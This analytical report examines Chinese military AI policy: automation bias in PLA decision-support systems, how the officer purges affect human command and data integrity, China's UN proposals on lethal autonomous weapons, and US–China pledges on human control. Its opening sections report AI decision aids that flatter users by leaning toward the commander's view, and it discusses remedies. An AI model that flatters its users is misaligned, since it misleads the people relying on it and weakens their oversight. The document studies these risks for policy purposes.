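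The article also proposed remedies, which Sputnik Arabic (2026) summarized from the *South China Morning Post*'s coverage:

- In sensitive tasks, the system should show its basic assumptions, the evidence against its conclusion, alternative scenarios and the level of risk.
- People should review the output, and different models should check one another before anyone decides.
- The PLA should improve the algorithms, strengthen institutional oversight and train its people to question what AI tells them.

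Requiring evidence against the conclusion is the most direct remedy, because it should bring the two radio intercepts to the commander's attention. But reading that evidence takes time. If it added 15 seconds to each review, the headquarters with 60 targets would need 15 officers instead of eight.

Using several models works only if they make different mistakes. If two models are each wrong in 10 percent of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 1 percent. Models trained on similar texts and ratings may be biased toward the commander's view in the same way, and their agreement would then only make him more confident. A better check would be to give the second model the raw reports without the commander's opinion.

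Automation bias is more likely to weaken human review than the other remedies. The *PLA Daily* article warned that people who trust a model too much check it less and become worse at finding errors. Outside China, Jonathan Kwik recommends a similar combination of remedies for military assistants that flatter their users, with both better design and better training, according to the Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men*.

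### The dilemma about firing authority

If people are slow, inattentive and easy to flatter, an army might consider letting machines fire by themselves. A weapon deters an enemy only if the enemy believes that its owner would use it. Rong and Hu, the National Defense University scholars who wrote about AGI, argued that its deterrent effect will be much weaker if it needs human permission to fire, but that without this requirement, machines will decide who lives and dies. They did not resolve this dilemma, though the defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, has since objected to giving algorithms that power.

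Refusing to let machines fire without human approval does not always weaken deterrence. A missile submarine that survives an attack can retaliate the next day, so the attacker gains little if the submarine's commander takes time to decide. A state can therefore keep people in charge by making its weapons harder to destroy, although that costs far more than changing a software setting. Delay would be fatal in defence against incoming missiles, but there the machine mostly fires at objects with nobody on board. The dilemma is hardest for automatic attacks on crewed ships and airfields, which may need to be fast and will kill people.

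A rival cannot see whether a state has given a machine permission to fire. If a state gives that permission secretly, it accepts the risk of a mistaken attack without deterring anyone. It could instead falsely claim to have given permission, and may gain some deterrence without that risk. But a rival that believed the claim might automate its own weapons in response, or strike first in a crisis.

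### The purges

The principle of human command also depends on capable commanders. Lim argues that the PLA is running out of experienced commanders while insisting that they are irreplaceable.

The removals are well documented. China Leadership Monitor dates the current wave to July 2023, when the leaders of the Rocket Force lost their posts. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior generals, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the CMC, and Miao Hua, its former head of political work. CNA's *China names new Central Military Commission vice chair* calls this the largest single purge of senior officers since China's reform era began.

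On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the highest-ranking officer, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department. The legislature formally removed both from the commission on 28 August, according to *China removes 2 top generals from highest military body* (Mahmud, 2026). For officers below the commission, CSIS's *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* draws on a database of more than 100 senior officers "purged or potentially purged" since 2022, so not all of them have been confirmed as dismissed.

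The high command lost much of its operational experience through these removals. Infobae's *Xi Jinping amplía la purga de generales de alto rango en China* (2026) reports that Zhang Youxia had fought in the 1979 war with Vietnam. The surviving general, Zhang Shengmin, has not built his career in operations or training, according to CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military*.

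Lim wrote in August 2026 that Xi could refill the commission at one meeting of the party's Central Committee. The committee met in October, but Zhang Shengmin remained the commission's only member besides Xi, according to NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026). This fits Lim's view that Xi finds the vacancies acceptable. Xi may also be waiting for the party congress in the second half of 2027, which Mint expects to shape the military leadership for the next five years.

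One level down, officers are filling vacant posts. Of the five theatre commands, which would direct operations in a war, the eastern and central commands have confirmed commanders. The *South China Morning Post* identified likely commanders for the other three from the insignia that generals wore at the October meeting, according to UA.News' *Likely new military command chiefs spotted at China’s plenum*. Beijing has not announced these appointments, and some may be temporary. Nathan Attrill of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told CNA in August that the PLA was restoring day-to-day command faster than Xi was rebuilding confidence in the officers concerned.

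Analysts disagree about whether the purge will harm the PLA. Those who spoke to CNA for *Fall of the 'Fujian clique'* in October 2025 did not expect it to harm operations or modernization, but this was before Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli fell. In August 2026, Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute said in a story carried by Infobae that the purge would probably limit preparations for a major conflict in the short term. In an editorial that Mahmud quotes, *PLA Daily* instead accused Zhang and Liu themselves of "immense damage" to combat effectiveness.

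Lim's contradiction is clearest in the high command, which may have lost someone with the standing to tell Xi that a plan would fail. These removals do not show that the PLA is running out of officers to review targets or command a battalion, because those officers rank far below the generals in the CSIS database. Zhang Youxia's combat experience was also nearly half a century old.

Fear among the remaining officers may do more harm to human control. Lim cites one estimate that permanent appointees fill barely a fifth of the key leadership posts and temporary ones fill nearly half. An acting commander can reject a program's plan, but he has a strong reason not to if he hopes for a permanent appointment and his superiors favour the program.

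### Fear and false reports

The same fear can corrupt the data that AI uses. FPRI made a similar point about war games, but Lim names the purges as a cause and identifies the systems most at risk. These are decision support systems that rely on readiness reports, supply figures and personnel records from officers who have watched their superiors disappear. Software that recognizes ships or tracks submarines is much less exposed, because it learns mainly from sensor data.

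The PLA's leaders know about false reporting. In disciplinary regulations issued at the end of 2025, the CMC warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Lim found the phrase "data fabrication" (数据造假) six times in *PLA Daily* in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. The rise could reflect a campaign against fabrication rather than an increase in it.

None of the articles Lim searched drew a connection between political pressure to misreport and the data that military AI depends on. He suggests that officers may not have noticed the connection, or may see it but be unable to publish it because it would put the blame on Xi's own campaign. Lim thinks open sources cannot show which explanation is right. Either way, the PLA cannot openly debate a remedy in its own newspaper.

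A purge could also make reports more honest if it punished the officers who lied. Suppose an officer with an unready brigade has a 30 percent chance of losing his post if he admits it. If he lies, inspectors have a 10 percent chance of catching him, and he will certainly lose his post if they do, so he is safer lying. If better inspections raised the chance of catching him to 40 percent, he would be safer telling the truth. The new regulations will help only if inspectors can find false reports and superiors do not punish officers for honest ones.

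A fabricated exercise result becomes training data only if someone uses it to train a system, so Lim overstates the problem when he writes that every one does. He does not identify a Chinese system that learned from a false report. The danger is plausible because the PLA has a problem with false reports and plans to build software that would use them. Engineers could reduce the danger by comparing reports with fuel use, repair records and unannounced inspections.

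### Does Xi want machines to compensate?

Lim suggests that Xi may be betting on AI to make up for the damage done by his own political control. The CSET researchers similarly argue that China's leaders may use AI to compensate for a weak officer corps.

The timing gives the idea some support, since the PLA has been seeking decision support software while Xi removes its commanders. Kania suggested in 2017 that AI might appeal to the PLA as a way around its persistent personnel and bureaucratic problems. But those problems are older than the current purges, which weakens the link between the purges and the interest in AI. Xi called for intelligentization in 2017 and the party set its goal in 2020, both before the Rocket Force's leaders were removed. Armies without such purges want similar tools. The Dutch army, for example, is developing its own language model for use in wartime, according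 to the Asser Institute.

The purges have other possible explanations, none of which requires a plan to replace commanders with software. Victor Shih of the University of California, San Diego, told Infobae's source that corruption could account for some of the recent removals, since hundreds of billions of dollars in purchases pass through the commission each year. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA analyst, thought Xi was removing officers loyal to Zhang Youxia. Lim mentions some analysts who believe Zhang and Liu disagreed with Xi about the pace of modernization.

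*PLA Daily* has consistently rejected replacing commanders with machines, which also counts against Lim's inference. Lim replies that the leadership may be imposing the change against the military's stated position. That is possible, but the newspaper belongs to the commission that Xi chairs, so he could use it to prepare officers for the change if he wanted them to accept machines as substitutes. Xi's private intentions can't be inferred from the newspaper's position, but it is still evidence against a policy of substitution.

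So far, Xi has filled many of the vacant posts with other people, though he has not confirmed all of them. Lim also suggests an explanation that does not involve machines: the commission is nearly empty because Xi now exercises operational authority himself and through his personal staff.

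## China's official position on human control of weapons

Chinese diplomats have presented their government's position on human control of weapons at the United Nations since 2016, and Xi has discussed the subject with two American presidents. These statements carry more authority than an essay in *PLA Daily*, but several of them commit China to very little.

### The papers to the UN talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its members first met to discuss "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in 2014 and set up a group of government experts in 2016, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018).

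*The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* to the 2016 review conference called an agreed definition of autonomous weapons the precondition for discussing anything else. It also supported a binding protocol like the one on blinding lasers, as Kania recounts in Lawfare. She found no such support in the delegation's next paper, of April 2018, but a few days after its release the delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online essay, describes China as still endorsing a binding instrument in 2018, which fits the announcement better than the paper.

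The 2018 paper contained a definition with five features. The diplomats used nearly the same list in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), this time to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons:

1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control "during the entire process of executing a task".
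3. Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution: it learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

In 2018, the diplomats had called the fourth feature "indiscriminate effects". A more important change is that the list now defines only the lethal autonomous weapons that states should ban, rather than all of them.

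The 2022 paper proposes a ban on systems "with all of the five characteristics", but it introduces the list with the ambiguous words "include but not limited to". These could mean that some other feature might also make a weapon unacceptable, or that a weapon might need a sixth feature besides these five. Reaching Critical Will, a group that follows the talks, describes the five as "a package" in its *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*. That is the most natural reading, and it means that a weapon with only four of the features would not be banned.

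"Acceptable" weapons may have a high degree of autonomy if they are always under human control and people can suspend them at any time. They must also comply with the laws of war, which require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. But the diplomats wanted each country to decide for itself how to regulate these weapons.

### Three invented weapons

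The definition is easier to judge when applied to particular weapons, such as the following three. The first is a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds an enemy radar. Its operator can order it to abort. The second is a swarm of 100 explosive drones that attacks warships in a fixed area. Its designers left out radio receivers to prevent jamming, so nobody can recall the drones. The third is a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself after a sailor switches it on. The sailor can also switch it off. None of the three learns in use.

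| Feature | Loitering munition | Swarm | Ship's gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can kill | Yes | Yes | Yes, though it aims at missiles |
| No human control during the task | No | Yes, after launch | No |
| Nobody can stop it | No | Yes | No |
| Kills regardless of target | No | No | No |
| Learns beyond expectations | No | No | No |
| **Falls under the proposed ban** | No | No | No |
| **Meets the test for "acceptable"** | Yes, while the abort link works | No | Probably |

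Chinese diplomats asked states to sort autonomous weapons into two categories, but the swarm fits neither. The proposed ban would not cover it because it lacks two of the five features, and it doesn't count as acceptable because nobody can suspend it. Even if engineers let the swarm invent new tactics in flight, the ban still wouldn't cover it as long as it attacked only warships, because it would have only four of the features.

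Under China's 2022 paper, a loitering munition is acceptable only while its operator can communicate with it. If the enemy jams the link, the operator can no longer suspend the attack "at any time". The paper does not address lost communications, so a state could reasonably claim either that an abort command is enough or that the munition must also turn back when it loses contact.

Navies already use guns like the third weapon. CNAS (2022) reported that nuclear command systems in the United States and China still required a human decision but that shipboard defence systems did not. Chinese diplomats wanted the UN talks to treat defensive weapons separately from offensive ones, and weapons aimed at equipment separately from those aimed at people. Greece wanted to leave out defensive weapons such as missile interceptors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 2*. But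 naval guns of this kind can mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile.

### Is the definition too narrow?

Kania criticized the 2018 definition as very narrow and saw "strategic ambiguity" in China's position. In her article *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), also published by the think tank CNAS, she points out that the delegation announced its support for a ban on 13 April 2018, the same day that the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The delegation also stressed that the ban should cover only use, so China could have developed, built and stored such weapons without breaking it.

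The fourth feature makes the definition especially narrow. A weapon that kills regardless of its target would kill the troops who launched it, so few commanders would want one. Designers could exempt almost any weapon from the ban by giving it a list of permitted targets, even if it recognized them badly. An old-fashioned land mine comes closer to the definition than any of the three invented weapons. It is lethal, works without human control, cannot be switched off from a distance and explodes whoever steps on it, but it does not learn.

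Other critics object to the first feature, lethality. Canada warned that emphasizing it could leave states free to make and use non-lethal autonomous weapons. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, prefers to drop the word "lethal" because lethality depends on a weapon's use and effects rather than its design. For example, a drone without explosives could cause deaths in a hospital by blinding a power station's sensors.

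The Chinese diplomats defended a narrow definition in 2022 by arguing that a broader discussion would raise more disagreements and make any result harder to reach. They added that general prohibitions could weaken legitimate defence and even peaceful uses of the technology. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) similarly argues that a complete ban on military AI is unlikely, because so much of the technology is civilian, but that states might agree to restrict certain uses.

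The protocol on blinding lasers supports this argument. In 1995, states agreed to ban lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, and left other military lasers legal. They banned the use and transfer of these weapons but not their production, so there is a precedent for China's limit to "use only". But the protocol banned a weapon that an army might well have wanted, and it is much harder to name an army that wants a weapon with all five of the features China lists.

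Narrowness has not brought quick agreement either. Wareham recorded that 84 countries attended the April 2018 meeting and that five of them rejected any new law. China's *Working paper* (2025) still called for "substantive progress as soon as possible", described the CCW as the best forum for the subject and urged states to keep building consensus. The CCW works by consensus, so one state can block a treaty, and a state that wants no limits on its own weapons can safely praise the forum. But a state may also prefer the CCW because it wants the major military powers inside any treaty, since a ban without them would restrain few of the most advanced programmes.

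A more useful narrow ban would prohibit weapons that choose their own targets and that nobody can stop, whether or not they have the other features. It would cover the swarm but not the loitering munition or the ship's gun, and it would follow from China's own test for acceptable weapons. But many missiles already search for a target in their last seconds of flight and cannot be recalled, so negotiators would have to decide how long or how widely a weapon may search before the ban applies.

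### The summits on military AI

Since 2023, governments have discussed "responsible AI in the military domain" at a separate series of summits. China endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, but not the blueprint that about 60 countries supported in Seoul in September 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 participating countries signed a declaration, but China and the United States did not. None of these documents is legally binding.

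China's refusals to sign are poor evidence that it opposes human control. It may object to particular passages, or to governments writing rules outside the UN. The American refusal in 2026 also gave Beijing a reason to wait, since signing would have meant accepting principles that its main rival had not accepted.

### The nuclear agreement of 2024

Xi and Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had been reluctant to discuss the subject. *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (The Diplomat, 2024), published four months earlier, explains that the United States had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep humans involved in such decisions, and had made a similar commitment with Britain and France. Beijing could therefore suspect Washington of seeking a concession in return for a promise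 it had already made.

If CNAS was right in 2022 that both sides already required a human decision, neither had to change much. The agreement is still useful because a later leader who wanted to automate a launch would have to break a public commitment.

The agreement doesn't cover conventional weapons or most of what happens before a leader decides on nuclear use. For example, early-warning software might report 40 incoming missiles, leaving the president ten minutes to respond. If he ordered retaliation, a human would have decided, as the two leaders agreed, even if he had relied on software that mistook a satellite launch and its debris for an attack. The agreement also doesn't stop either side from using AI to find the other's truck-mounted missiles.

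The leaders did not define human control or provide for inspections. CNAS (2026) recommended in May that the Trump administration reaffirm the commitment and hand it to working-level experts, who could settle what it means in practice. It also recommended extending the talks to conventional weapons, because armed forces were already using AI to plan strikes in Ukraine and the Middle East.

### The defence ministry's statement of March 2026

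The ministry's broadest statement came from Jiang Bin, the spokesman who had objected to giving algorithms power over life and death. TRT World reports that he was responding to news that the US Defense Department had demanded unrestricted military access to American companies' AI. He said that all relevant weapon systems "must be put under human control" and that military uses of AI must uphold "human primacy". He warned of a future like that in the film *The Terminator* and promised that China would work with other countries on rules for AI, with the UN at the centre.

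The principle goes well beyond the 2022 proposal. China's ban would not cover the swarm that nobody can recall, but it is hard to see how that swarm could be "under human control" after launch. If the ministry applied Jiang's words literally, the PLA could not field it. But Jiang did not say which systems were "relevant" or whether choosing the target area would count as control, so his answer can be interpreted in other ways.

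Most of the statement criticized the United States. Jiang opposed using a lead in AI to seek "absolute military dominance" or to violate other countries' sovereignty, and objected to AI that "excessively" affects decisions in war. His wording allows some influence, but he did not say how much. *PLA Daily* cited the Iran war as a reason to adopt AI faster. These positions are compatible if a government wants software to work quickly while humans still take time to make decisions. However, Jiang's criticism of the United States does not show how China itself behaves.

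### The dialogue with Washington

Chinese and American officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. China described it as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

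On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that in their AI dialogue, the United States and China would compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). They would also set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Bessent expected the coming summit in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

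It is unclear whether the dialogue has held a formal session. The Chinese commerce ministry announced that another new body, the Board of Trade, had met by video on 13 November, but The Straits Times' summit report, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, mentions no comparable meeting on AI. It is also unclear whether the dialogue covers weapons. Bessent did not mention them, and his agenda would apply to a civilian chatbot as well as to a targeting program. Bessent created the dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Both are economic officials with no authority over how the military uses its weapons.

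Trump and Xi did discuss military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, if Bessent's account is right. He told the television channel CNBC the next day that they had reached an agreement, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing it in three ways:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes.
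- The technology should not act autonomously in "major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These are three different rules. The first would forbid the ship's gun from firing automatically, unless switching it on counts as involvement. The second would probably allow the gun but might forbid the swarm. The third would allow both, because a human commander is involved in launching the swarm.

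The Chinese account is vaguer still. Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's report of the meeting in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He was discussing the safety risks of AI in general and did not mention weapons in the passage. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the military agreement. The evidence that Xi accepted it is therefore an American official's summary of a private conversation. Xi may well have agreed, since the principle resembles what his defence ministry said in March, but nobody can hold him to wording his government has not published.

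Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the two countries need to define clearly which decisions people must make. Otherwise, he expects commanders under wartime pressure to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

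### Attempts to agree on terms

Scholars and former officials have been working on such definitions outside government. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Members of both delegations wrote *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, which includes a contribution by Sisson. In September 2026 Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, in which one author gives an American perspective and another a Chinese one on steps the two states could take towards acceptable uses of AI in national security.

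Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reports that the unofficial talks had not produced an agreed glossary. The Chinese participants had begun to explain more concretely what they meant by "meaningful human control", a term the American side's vocabulary did not include. These experts had met for years and did not have to bind their governments, yet they still had not agreed on terms. The two presidents are therefore unlikely to have meant exactly the same thing by "involved" after speaking for an hour.

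### What another state could check

The commitments differ in what they restrict and in how easily a rival could detect a violation.

| Commitment | What it covers | Its force | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN paper of 2022 | Weapons with all five features | A proposal, with no effect unless states adopt a treaty | Whether a recall command works, by demonstration |
| Xi–Biden agreement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | A political promise by two leaders | Very little from outside |
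| Defence ministry statement, March 2026 | "Relevant" weapon systems | A spokesman's statement of principle | Nothing, until China names the systems and the form of control |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | Major military actions, on most versions | An oral agreement that one side has described | Nothing, until there is a text |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Warnings about serious AI incidents | An agreed mechanism with no published rules | Whether a warning arrived after a known incident |

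Human control is harder for inspectors to verify than the number of missiles because it depends on software. A Chinese crew could show American visitors a swarm that turns back on command, but a technician could load a different version of the software the next morning. The visitors would need access to the code to judge whether a weapon can learn beyond what its designers expected, and no navy is likely to grant that to its main rival.

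Records made during an operation would be more informative. If a weapon kept a sealed log of who approved each shot and when, its owner could open the relevant part after an accident. Suppose a Chinese drone fires on a foreign patrol boat and Beijing reports a malfunction through the incident channel within the hour. The other government has to decide quickly whether to believe it. A log showing that an officer ordered the drone to stop 20 seconds before it fired would support Beijing's explanation, although a government trying to hide an attack could forge such a log.
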